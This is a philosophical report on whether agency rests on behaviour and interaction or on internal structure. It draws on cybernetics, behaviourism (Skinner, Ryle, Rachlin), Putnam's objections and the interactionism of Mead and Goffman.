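# Whether agency can be grounded in observable interaction rather than internal structure

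## What it means to ground agency in observable interaction

In the ordinary sense, an agent is something that acts, especially toward goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action notes that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a way that a fire does not, even if the fire changes its surroundings far more. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists disagree about what makes the difference. External grounding, as this report calls it, is the thesis that facts about agency depend only on behaviour and interaction. The opposing thesis, internalism, is that these facts depend partly on whatever inside a system produces its behaviour, such as mental states, an algorithm or a bodily organisation.

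A household thermostat is enough to show the difference. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a simple one from the outside. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. With *T* for the temperature and *s* for the setting, the whole description fits in three lines:

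- if *T* ≥ *s* + 1, heat off
- if *T* ≤ *s* − 1, heat on
- otherwise, the same as a moment ago

An internal description of a thermostat covers its parts. In an old wall-mounted model, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the room warms, because one metal expands more than the other. The bending strip pulls open an electrical contact, and the furnace stops. A small magnet holds the contact closed until the strip pulls hard enough to break it free, which keeps the furnace from switching rapidly on and off near the set temperature. A newer model replaces the strip and magnet with a sensor whose electrical resistance varies with temperature, a chip that compares the reading with a stored number, and a memory cell that holds the last command.

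McCarthy thought one could legitimately ascribe to a thermostat the belief that the room is too cold, though he admitted that he said so partly to provoke and that nobody needs the idea to understand thermostats. His better point was that the beliefs one would ascribe vary less from one thermostat to the next than the mechanisms do. Two thermostats that work differently inside can therefore share the same outside description.

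Some definitions of an agent include thermostats and others don't. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition excludes thermostats because it requires that nobody specified the system's behaviour in advance.

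### The terms of the dispute

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the classic statement of the outside description in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. They define an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it. Behaviour is then what a system outputs in response to its input, as an outside observer could record it. Internal structure is whatever inside the system produces that behaviour, such as the strip and magnet in one thermostat and the chip and memory cell in the other.

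A policy is the full rule linking each history of inputs and outputs to the system's next output. If *o* stands for an input and *a* for an output, a policy π fixes each output by

*a*ₜ = π(*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ),

or, where chance enters, fixes the probability of each possible output. The history matters even for a thermostat. When the room is exactly at the set temperature the heat may be on or off, depending on which of the two limits the room reached last. A policy only pairs histories with outputs, and many different mechanisms can do the pairing, much as *x* + *x* and 2*x* give the same results by different operations, an example from the research note *Behavior versus structure*.

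A disposition is how a system would behave in circumstances that may never occur. For example, a thermostat in a mild seaside town would turn on the heat at thirty below zero, though no one will ever see it do so. A policy includes all such dispositions, so inferring one from a finite set of observations requires assumptions about the cases not observed.

The remaining two terms, interaction and situation, concern more than one party. An interaction is an exchange in which each party's behaviour depends on the other's. A thermostat and its room come close, because each affects the other, but theorists who build on interaction mostly have in mind parties that answer one another, as in a conversation or a quarrel. A situation is the setting, participants and rules of a particular interaction. The same raised hand is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a classroom.

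### Three questions about agency

People who argue about agency often conflate three questions: what has to be true of a thing for it to be an agent, how an observer can tell that it is one, and what explains the things it does. Answering one of these leaves the others surprisingly open.

A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but the illness is the underlying infection. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) used a similar comparison to describe realism about belief, the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about a person that outsiders can often guess with great reliability. He contrasted this with interpretationism, which likens having a belief to having style or talent, and he wanted to keep something of both views. Someone who takes the realist view of agency can say without contradiction that agency consists in internal structure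 and that we detect it through behaviour.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "agent" for a system with an internal architecture capable of agency. They list seven capacities that the architecture may realise to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to anchor scores low but above zero, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Both show their capacities in how they move. But a grain of sand tossed about by a current, they add, differs fundamentally from the larva even if it moves in a similar pattern. They therefore treat movement as good but fallible evidence of agency.

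The most widely held philosophical theory of action leaves room for grounding agency in either internal structure or observable behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the theory holds that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. Most defenders of the theory think a creature must really have these inner states, but some philosophers think we may ascribe them to animals whenever doing so best explains what the animals do.

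The opposite pair of answers is just as coherent, though it gets less attention. Being an agent could consist wholly in having certain dispositions to behave, even if we sometimes use internal structure as evidence of those dispositions. For example, an engineer who wants to know what a thermostat would do at thirty below may find it quickest to open the case and trace the wiring.

Because behaviour is so often the evidence for agency, it is easy to move from how we detect agency to what agency consists in without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry describes the step from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" as short and in some ways appealing, since people learn to use words like "believe" and "want" by watching what others do. The measles case shows that steps of this form can fail, and much of the dispute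 is about whether this one does.

The question of explanation is independent of the other two. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He finds it incredible that physiology will reveal anything common to all these episodes but absent from other kinds of behaviour. The explanation "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does unite them. A person could accept that this explanation captures the pattern and still hold that wants are states of the brain. Conversely, a person could hold that agency is nothing more than behaviour and still explain why the heat came on at ten past six by pointing to the strip.

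The slime mould shows how the three questions get confused. When placed in a maze, this brainless single-celled organism explores the passages, withdraws from dead ends and settles on the shortest path to food. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, reports that a control theorist would grant it minimal agency, a developmental biologist would call it clearly goal-directed, a cognitive scientist would probably deny it agency because it lacks memory and represented goals, and a computer scientist would see optimisation without "true" agency. All four could agree on every movement the organism made. Hallgren concludes that agency is a way of modelling a system, chosen for its predictions, and notes that the four fields do make different predictions. An internalist could reply that the four are answering different questions, or that some of them have the wrong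 account of what agency is.

### Four strengths of external grounding

Defenders of external grounding also differ among themselves over how much outside evidence to admit.

The narrowest version considers only the record of what a system did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds this version in a formal definition that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, on which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly by citing an objective that the behaviour serves. The paper objects that a record can look purposeful by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but no one thinks the rock is trying to reduce it. Similarly, a timer that happened to switch the furnace at the same minutes as the thermostat all winter would leave an identical log.

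The timer and the thermostat differ in their dispositions. If someone opened a window on a cold night, the thermostat would turn on the heat, while the timer would carry on as before. The devices differ in this way even if no one ever opens the window. Analytical behaviourists, who take talk of a mental state to be talk of how a person tends to behave in various circumstances, rely on evidence about dispositions. So does Dennett's interpretationism, which treats a system as a believer if treating it as a rational agent would reliably predict its behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues are harder to classify. They call a target-seeking torpedo purposeful and a clock not, because the clock, however orderly, has no final condition toward which it moves, and they judge this from the relation of output to input. But to know that signals from the target correct the torpedo's course, an observer must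 know where it would have gone had the target turned the other way, which can't be found in a log of a single run.

A third kind of evidence comes from changing what a system's actions bring about. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy were its actions to have different effects. They give the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability

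0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the odds for the cheese, the two figures change places, and a mouse that is aware of the swap will start going left. The thermostat does worse on this test. Rewire the heater so that it cools the room, and the thermostat will go on calling for "heat" as the room gets colder. By this definition it is not an agent.

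Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. In their view, the training process adapts, but the policy generally does not once it is frozen. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

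This test adds control over the surroundings. A policy alone doesn't specify what its outputs do to the world, but an experimenter who changes their effects can find out which effects the behaviour depends on. If a mouse learns about the swap by trial and error, its policy in the full sense already includes its new choices, as responses to a different history.

Interactionists also count a system's part in exchanges with others as evidence of agency, so the relevant facts are no longer about that system alone. Two people with the same dispositions might differ in agency because others answer one of them and ignore the other. This is a much stronger claim than the nearly universal view that people need others in order to become and remain capable agents, which makes relationships a cause of agency. The *Agency* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction for autonomy,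 or self-government, which it treats as relational in the strict sense only if relations to others are part of what autonomy is. The philosopher Andrea Westlund defends the strict version, on which autonomy requires a thoroughly dialogical readiness to answer to others.

Internalists can use all four kinds of evidence to detect agents, but they deny that these kinds of evidence, alone or together, constitute agency.

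### Leaving structure out and denying that it exists

Hardly any defenders of external grounding have believed that there is nothing inside an agent, though critics sometimes accuse them of it. Rosenblueth and colleagues say openly that their method omits the intrinsic organisation of the object, and they contrast it with a "functional" method, which mainly studies that organisation. Later in the paper they briefly use the functional method, comparing the eye, with its 6.5 million cones, to a television receiver that scans a picture with the equivalent of one. They also say that a machine able to anticipate the path of a moving light must have a structure adequate to the job. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices from water clocks to cybernetics, quotes a later question from Rosenblueth and Wiener: if a car follows a man down a road to run him over, what important difference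 does it make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism is steering? Someone who answers "none" can still expect the person and the mechanism to be very different inside.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner went further. His objection to inner states, as the *Behaviorism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, was "not that they do not exist" but that they have no relevance to a functional analysis. (By "functional" Skinner meant the dependence of behaviour on the environment, nearly the reverse of what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant by it.) This claim about explanation is much more contestable than leaving inner states out of a definition. Dennett leaves internal structure out of his definition, saying that all there is to being a believer is being reliably predictable as one. But he argues that when behaviour is rich and versatile, this criterion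 severely constrains what the system can be like inside.

An account of agency can also require internal structure without requiring mental states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an artificial agent to have mental states like a human being's, and a robot may cross a room successfully without the kind of beliefs about it that a person has. That alone does not make their account external, since two other accounts that do not require thought are still internalist. The "minimal agency" that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 does not require mental representation, so bacteria qualify. But it does require a system to maintain itself by its own metabolism, which excludes existing artificial systems however they behave. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) counts a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed but not as an agent, because agency requires the right hierarchical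 architecture inside.

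## Behaviourism and agency as a pattern of behaviour

Between the 1920s and about 1960, many psychologists and a fair number of philosophers were behaviourists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides behaviourism into three doctrines because a person can hold one without the others.

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study behaviour and not mental states, since science needs public evidence and mental states are private. John Watson, its best-known advocate, wanted a psychology that could predict the response from the stimulus and infer the stimulus from the response. The rule implies nothing about what an agent is, so a psychologist could follow it and still believe that agency belongs to the soul.

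Psychological behaviourists hold that stimuli, responses and a history of learning explain what people and animals do, with no ultimate appeal to anything mental. B. F. Skinner applied this view to agency in 1971, when he wrote that an experimental analysis transfers the functions once assigned to a free or autonomous person, one by one, to the environment.

Analytical behaviourism is the claim that talk about beliefs and wants means the same as talk about how people tend to behave. It is the only one of the three doctrines that amounts to a theory of what agency is, so the objections about belief, desire and pain are aimed mainly at it.

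### Skinner's case against inner causes

In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner (1953) complained that people invent inner causes on the spot. They say a professor goes to the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, forgets to set the reading because it slipped his mind, and grows tedious because his mind is failing. In each case the only evidence for the state of mind is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In Skinner's view, "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts.

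In Skinner's more careful argument, an experimenter puts a glass of water in front of someone and asks how probable it is that the person will drink. Withholding water for long enough makes drinking almost certain, and heating the room, forcing exercise or salting the food all raise the probability. Making the person drink a large quantity beforehand brings it close to zero. Skinner grants that an inner condition, thirst, may come between these treatments and the drinking. But he argues that if we infer the thirst from the drinking, it explains nothing, and if we infer it from the treatment, we still need to know about the treatment. We can also make someone thirsty only through treatments of this kind.

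Write *e* for what happens to the organism, *t* for its thirst and *d* for the probability that it drinks. If *t* = *f*(*e*) and *d* = *g*(*t*), then

*d* = *g*(*f*(*e*)),

and a psychologist can study drinking as a function of the treatment without ever mentioning thirst. Learning more about thirst might throw light on that function, Skinner says, but could not alter it.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't make thirst irrelevant. The variable *e* has to include everything in the organism's past that affects drinking, and nobody knows all of that. Skinner conceded that independent information about the inner condition would let us predict the drinking without the history, and that the inner condition would be the preferable variable because it exists now. He thought that such information was seldom if ever available and that no one could alter the relevant neural processes directly. This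 is no longer true. Neuroscientists can make a mouse drink when it has already had all the water it wants, by using light to switch on certain neurons. The mouse's drinking then depends on those neurons and not on deprivation. Skinner foresaw such a technique and answered that we would still have to analyse the enormous range of behaviour that people control from outside. He was right, but this shows only that the outside variables are one good way to explain behaviour, not that they are the only way.

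Critics also object that a history of rewards affects behaviour only through the way a person represents things. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone repeatedly rewarded for pointing at ice cream. The history has no effect if the person fails to see that the bowl contains ice cream, or wants to hide the fact. Skinner could reply that seeing and hiding are further behaviour with histories of their own, but he would then have to supply those histories. Many psychologists lost confidence that this was possible after the latent learning experiments, in which rats learned mazes without reward, and Noam Chomsky's review of Skinner's book on language.

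Other behaviourists did not share Skinner's objection to the inner link. Clark Hull and Edward Tolman placed variables inside the organism between stimulus and response, and defined each one by things an experimenter could observe. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, still counts this as mentalism because the explanation relies on unobserved states. He also quotes Skinner's later description of cognitive science as "premature neurology".

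### Purpose as a history of consequences

Skinner explained purposeful behaviour without appealing to inner states. He used operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a piece of behaviour change how probable similar behaviour is in future. A consequence that makes the behaviour more probable is called a reinforcer. On this account, an animal acts because of what followed similar acts in the past, whereas we would ordinarily say that it acts for the sake of a future result.

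One of Skinner's examples is a man walking down the street to mail a letter. The man might walk in exactly the same way for many other purposes, so the purpose can't be a property of the walking. Skinner took talk of purpose to refer to the variables that control the walking. The man's own report of his purpose is a plausible guess about those variables, based on long acquaintance with himself, and it can be wrong. He may carry a letter and post it, yet walk to the mailbox mainly because he has met someone important to him there before.

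The same account covers a search for something that isn't there. Skinner describes a pigeon trained to peck at a spot on the wall of a box. When the experimenter removes the spot, the pigeon goes back to the place again and again, cocks its eye and may give a weak peck. According to Skinner, the pigeon seems to be looking for the spot because it is repeating movements that used to bring the spot into view and were then followed by food. Likewise, a man who lifts magazines and opens drawers to find his glasses is doing what has turned up glasses before.

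This removes the puzzle of how a future event could cause a present one, but it has two weaknesses. First, if a reinforcer is by definition whatever makes behaviour more frequent, then "the rat presses more because food reinforced the pressing" is as empty as "he eats because he is hungry". Behaviourists can avoid this by identifying food as a reinforcer on one task and predicting its effect on another, but food sometimes leaves the rate of responding on the second task unchanged, even in a hungry animal. Second, the account makes purpose depend on the past. Two pigeons with the same dispositions today but different upbringings would have different purposes, or one might have none. The account still grounds purpose in external facts, but those facts go beyond what the pigeons do or would do.

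### Ryle on intelligent action

Ryle, who had no experimental programme, used *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the view that a hidden mental act stands behind every intelligent movement of the body. He named this view the ghost in the machine. He compared people who hold it to a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way they are organised.

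Ryle's best example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, except that he does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment and where the children can see him. The spectators admire his skill, which Ryle says is a disposition or a complex of dispositions. A camera can't record the skill separately because it isn't an event, just as a habit of talking loudly is neither loud nor quiet. The clown therefore does only one thing when he trips on purpose, with no inner act of deciding that must come before the fall.

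For Ryle, to call a performance intelligent is to make a testable claim about what else the performer would do. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, and a schoolboy thinking about cricket may multiply correctly by rote, but neither is reasoning. A boy who has never seen chess may make a legal knight's move by accident. We say that he knows the rules once he normally makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks them, even if he can't state a single rule. The parrot and a logician may say the same words but differ in their dispositions, as do the timer and the thermostat that produce the same log.

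Ryle also argued that the rival picture is incoherent. Suppose that

- an action is intelligent only if the agent has first considered, intelligently, what to do, and
- considering what to do is itself an action.

If acting intelligently required first considering how to act, that considering would itself need an earlier act of considering, and so on, so no one could ever begin. Ryle points out that a man about to rescue a swimmer has to call to mind a moral rule rather than a cooking recipe, and picking out the relevant rule already takes good sense. Similarly, a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to judge how they apply to the hill in front of him, which no further principle can do for him.

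The regress argument is convincing against the view that every intelligent act gets its intelligence from an earlier one. It is much weaker against internalism, because an inner cause needn't be an intelligent act. The magnet in the old thermostat steadies the furnace without any deliberation, and a mechanism in the brain might likewise bring the right rule to mind without deliberation about which rule to use, which would end the regress.

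Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of inner mental representations, took Ryle's challenge seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he said he could hardly think of an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply. He admitted that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to answer conceptual questions with mechanisms. Julia Tanney thinks he never resolved this problem. But even if Ryle is right that "intelligent" does not mean "produced by a particular mechanism", agency might still depend on the mechanism. Ned Block tried to show this with an imaginary machine that converses well by looking up its answers.

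### Purpose as feedback

The target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful has no history of reinforcement on its first run. Their theory came out of wartime research. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

They start from active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for its output. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Most of their examples work by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the output. Let *g* be the position of the goal, *x*ₜ the position of the system at step *t*, and *e*ₜ = *g* − *x*ₜ the error. A system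 that moves by a fraction *k* of the error at each step follows the rule

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *k e*ₜ, so that *e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) *e*ₜ.

With *k* = 0.5 the error halves each time, but with *k* = 2.5 it is multiplied by −1.5. A system that starts 10 centimetres short then overshoots by 15, falls short by 22.5, and never arrives. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a similar failure in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

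"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is continuously guided by its error, meaning its current distance from the goal. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast to be corrected, so it is purposeful but not teleological. Some feedback systems also predict. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to. None of these distinctions refers to what the system is made of, so they apply to both animals and machines. They also do not require a future cause, because the error that guides the behaviour exists in the present.

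In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950) pointed out that Rosenblueth and Wiener define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so that a perfectly still object "behaves" when other things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. His objection about the still object does little to weaken their account of purpose, because the object supplies no energy and so does not count as active.

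A search for lost glasses is harder for the feedback account to explain. If a visitor has taken the glasses home by mistake, the man lifting magazines to look for them receives no signal from them and has no error to reduce. Skinner's account handles this case, but the feedback account doesn't, at least without something inside the man that stands in for the glasses.

A further difficulty is that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, as Rosenblueth and colleagues admit. They defend the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. They say that when we lift a glass, we select a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions, and they call this a physiological fact. Their definition mentions only what an observer can record, but they justify it partly by a fact about internal organisation.

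### Belief and desire as patterns in time

In *Teleological Behaviorism* (1992), the psychologist Howard Rachlin openly brought final causes back into behaviourism. He distinguished a psychology of efficient causes, which explains how a particular act comes about, from a psychology of final causes, which explains why it occurs in terms of external objects and goals. He placed physiological psychology, cognitive psychology and Skinner's behaviourism in the efficient-cause group.

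Rachlin held that everyday psychological words stand for patterns of overt behaviour over time. *Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis* (2017) contrasts this with Skinner's wish to eliminate such words from the science. Suppose a woman wants to learn Greek. On Rachlin's view, her wanting is the whole pattern of behaviour that includes the evening classes, the vocabulary cards on the train and the letters to a cousin in Athens. One evening's study is part of the wanting, as a bar is part of a tune. In *Multiscale Behavior Analysis and Molar Behaviorism*, Baum (2018) defends a related view of behaviour in general, which he takes to be an interaction between organism and environment. He argues that because behaviour takes time, its units must be extended activities.

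Treating a desire as a pattern of behaviour answers Skinner's charge that explanations citing desires are redundant. "She is studying tonight because she wants to learn Greek" fits one evening into a pattern that covers many others, so we know what to expect next week. This view also explains why a single observation rarely settles what someone wants.

But suppose the woman enrols on Monday and dies in an accident on Tuesday. Either she never wanted to learn Greek, which seems false, or the pattern includes what she would have gone on to do. The second option brings the view close to Ryle's, which explains wanting in terms of dispositions. Rachlin also leaves silent thought out of the pattern, whereas Ryle counted sums done in the head as calculation and held that their privacy made them no better or worse. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues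 that no behaviourist can explain inner speech and mental imagery, among other things.

### The circle of belief and desire

Many philosophers regard a different objection as fatal to analytical behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both published versions of it in 1957. Imagine that a behaviourist offers this analysis:

- Ann believes that it is raining if and only if she is disposed to take an umbrella when she goes out.

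If Ann enjoys getting soaked, she will believe that it is raining and leave the umbrella in the hall. The behaviourist can add "provided she wants to stay dry", but "wants" is a mental word and needs an analysis too:

- Ann wants to stay dry if and only if she is disposed to take an umbrella when it is raining.

If Ann wants to stay dry, she will take her umbrella only if she believes that it is raining and that umbrellas keep off rain. We can't define the belief and the desire independently of each other. When Ann leaves the umbrella behind, she may think the day is dry and want to stay dry, or she may think it is raining and want to get wet.

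One reply is to define the whole group of mental words at once. Schlosser does this with a Ramsey sentence, a formula that replaces theoretical words with variables. David Lewis had used the device for functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever states play certain causal roles. A much shortened version for Ann would be:

- There are states *x* and *y* such that signs of rain tend to put Ann in *x*, and *x* and *y* together tend to make her take an umbrella. Ann believes that it is raining if and only if she is in *x*.

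The right-hand side no longer contains mental terms, so the analysis is no longer circular. But *x* and *y* must stand for something. Schlosser takes them to be the causal bases of Ann's dispositions, the properties in her that ground them, as the molecular structure of a glass grounds its fragility. He has independent reasons for introducing such bases. Suppose a sorcerer stands ready to toughen a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is fragile now, so we can't simply equate its fragility with what would happen if something struck it.

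This reply gives definitions that are not circular, but they make whether Ann believes that it is raining depend on whether she has distinct internal states that interact in the right way. On the definitions used here, that is a mild form of internalism, even though it leaves open what the states are made of. Schlosser still calls the result behaviourism, because the states need not represent anything, and rejects it on other grounds.

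A behaviourist who wants to rely only on observable behaviour can assign Ann a whole set of beliefs and desires that fits everything she is disposed to do. If she leaves her umbrella at home, she may think the day is dry, or she may think it is raining and want to get wet. She will bring in the washing if she thinks it is raining, but leave it on the line if she thinks the day is dry. Each further disposition rules out some combinations, and no one needs to define any single belief. Whether the dispositions ever leave just one combination is a separate question, which also arises when economists infer people's preferences from their choices.

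I think the second reply is better for external grounding. It gives up translating mental words one at a time, which was the distinctive aim of analytical behaviourism. But it keeps the claim that what Ann believes and wants depends only on her dispositions, and the circle is no argument against that claim. "Believes" and "wants" may be definable only together even if any two people with all the same dispositions must believe and want the same things.

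### Pain without pain behaviour

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) attacked the dependence claim itself by comparing pain to a disease. Doctors once knew polio only by its symptoms, but when they found the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. They had been using the word "polio" for the cause of the symptoms all along. He argued that pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and groaning, and that a cause is not a construction out of its effects.

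He then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who for ideological reasons have trained themselves to suppress every wince and scream. They feel pain and dislike it, but they mention it only in pleasant, calm voices. After millions of years, their children are born with the same self-control. He also imagined an "X-world", where people don't even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder in pain may still think that he will scream if it goes on for another minute, and that he mustn't because it would disgrace his family. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, then no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain.

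*Some objections to behaviorism*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, addresses why an imaginary case should show anything about us, who are not even super-spartans. The case is relevant because analytical behaviourism is a thesis about meaning. If "pain" means a tendency to behave in certain ways, a person in pain without that tendency should be as impossible as a married bachelor. The X-world would not be an objection to a behaviourist who claimed only that pain and behaviour go together in actual human beings.

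Behaviourists could object that the story is untestable, since nothing the X-worlders do would distinguish them from people who feel no pain. Putnam answers that we could look at their brains. Suppose human brains gave off waves that a simple code could convert into the person's unspoken thoughts in English, and the X-worlders' waves decoded just as well and were full of complaints of pain. We would reasonably conclude that they were in pain, much as we conclude from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, even though we have never heated cadmium there. This is a good answer, but the waves leave the head and are recorded by an instrument outside it, so they would count as behaviour on the very broad definition of output that Rosenblueth and colleagues use.

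A more promising reply is that the super-spartans do have the disposition to wince but are masking it. Putnam imagines one who gives up the ideology and begins to wince like anyone else, and he thinks it absurd that our right to ascribe pain to the whole species should depend on this one convert. But a disposition can exist without ever being displayed, just as the thermostat in the seaside town would respond to a night at thirty below even if one never comes. The behaviourist still has to state the disposition, however, and "She would wince if she stopped believing that wincing is shameful" mentions a belief, which brings back the circularity in the example of Ann's umbrella. The behaviourist could avoid the mental word by describing the conversion in outside terms, as so many months among people who groan freely, but Putnam could then imagine super-spartans whom no such treatment would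 change.

The philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place gave up the behaviourist account of experiences such as pain, which was Putnam's target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that the felt quality of an experience is present from the moment the experience begins and so can't be a disposition, but he continued to analyse beliefs, and other states that are about something, in behavioural terms. This concession does little harm to a theory of agency. Whatever the X-worlders feel, they are evidently agents, because they conceal their pain, keep up a pretence and protect their families from disgrace, and an observer who followed them for long enough could discover much of this from their conduct in other matters.

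Using Putnam's case against an external account of agency would require a being whose aims make no difference to anything it does or would do. This is much harder to imagine than a hidden pain, because an aim that would not lead to action under any circumstances hardly seems to be an aim. The nearest real case is a completely paralysed person who decides to raise an arm. A behaviourist can say that the arm would go up if the nerves were sound, but this describes what the person would do with a different body. The behaviourist then has to explain why repairing the nerves preserves the agent when other changes inside the skull might not.

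## Interactionism and agency as a product of social interaction

Skinner, Ryle and Rachlin all start with one organism and interpret its behaviour, whereas interactionists start with the exchange. Suppose a man at a racecourse turns to a stranger and says "Fifty on the grey". He has made a bet only if the stranger accepts, and neither the man's behaviour nor his dispositions can determine that. Interactionists think much of what people do depends on others' responses in this way, so they try to understand individuals through their part in exchanges and situations.

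Some interactionists use social interaction only to explain conduct. Others make the stronger claim that agency itself is a property of interaction, but there is much less evidence for this.

### Mead's conversation of gestures

George Herbert Mead taught social psychology at the University of Chicago until his death in 1931, and *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934) consists largely of his students' lecture notes. He starts with two hostile dogs, one of which gets ready to spring. The other shifts its stance in response, before any bite, and the first dog then responds to that shift, and so on. Mead called the early part of an act a gesture when another animal responds to it. He called the whole exchange a conversation of gestures, though neither dog is trying to tell the other anything.

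Mead holds that meaning is already present at this stage, as a relation between the gesture, the other animal's response and the outcome of the joint act that the gesture begins. A hen's cluck means food to a chick because the chick comes running and finds food. So far, the account doesn't depend on what happens inside either animal.

For Mead, a gesture becomes a "significant symbol" when it arouses the same response in the person making it as in others. Speech does this well because we hear our own voices much as others hear them, whereas we can't see our own scowls. Mead's example is a host who asks someone to bring a visitor a chair. The request also arouses in the host a tendency to fetch the chair, and if the other person is slow, the host gets it. Someone who can respond to their own gestures in this way can try out an act before performing it, and perhaps drop it. Mead held that thinking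 is an inward conversation of gestures.

Children extend this ability by playing other people's parts, such as a shopkeeper and then a customer. In baseball, a child has to be ready for what everyone else on the field will do, and Mead called the organised set of these players' attitudes the generalised other. He divided the self into a "me", the attitudes of others that a person has adopted, and an "I", the person's response to those attitudes, which even the person can't fully predict.

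Mead thought social psychology should start from observable conduct but should not ignore the inner phase of an act, so he was not a pure externalist. He compared John Watson's dismissal of mental images to the Queen in *Alice in Wonderland* shouting "Off with their heads!" He also allowed that a self, once it has arisen, can supply its own social experience, so we can conceive of a solitary self but not of one that arose outside society. For example, a castaway who has learned to argue with himself can go on deliberating alone. On this view, such agents can only arise through interaction, which an internalist can accept.

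### Situations and the people in them

The sociologist Erving Goffman summed up interactionism in *Interaction Ritual* (1967): "Not, then, men and their moments. Rather moments and their men." He proposed to study the relations among the acts of people in one another's presence rather than individual psychology. He defined a social situation as any place where people can monitor one another, such as a lift or a waiting room.

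One pattern Goffman found is the repair of a small offence. A passenger steps on a stranger's foot, and the stranger says "Hey!" The passenger apologises, the stranger says it's all right, and the passenger thanks him. Goffman called these four moves challenge, offering, acceptance and thanks. Each makes sense only in its place. For example, an apology out of nowhere would baffle the stranger. We can predict the next move quite well without knowing anything about either person's character.

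But Goffman's account still requires people to have certain capacities. He asked what minimal model of the actor would explain how orderly behaviour emerges when people interact. An actor must at least notice when he has given offence, care how he appears and know how to put things right. Goffman left open what inside a person makes this possible. His proposal is about how to explain conduct, and it doesn't imply that situations fully account for agency.

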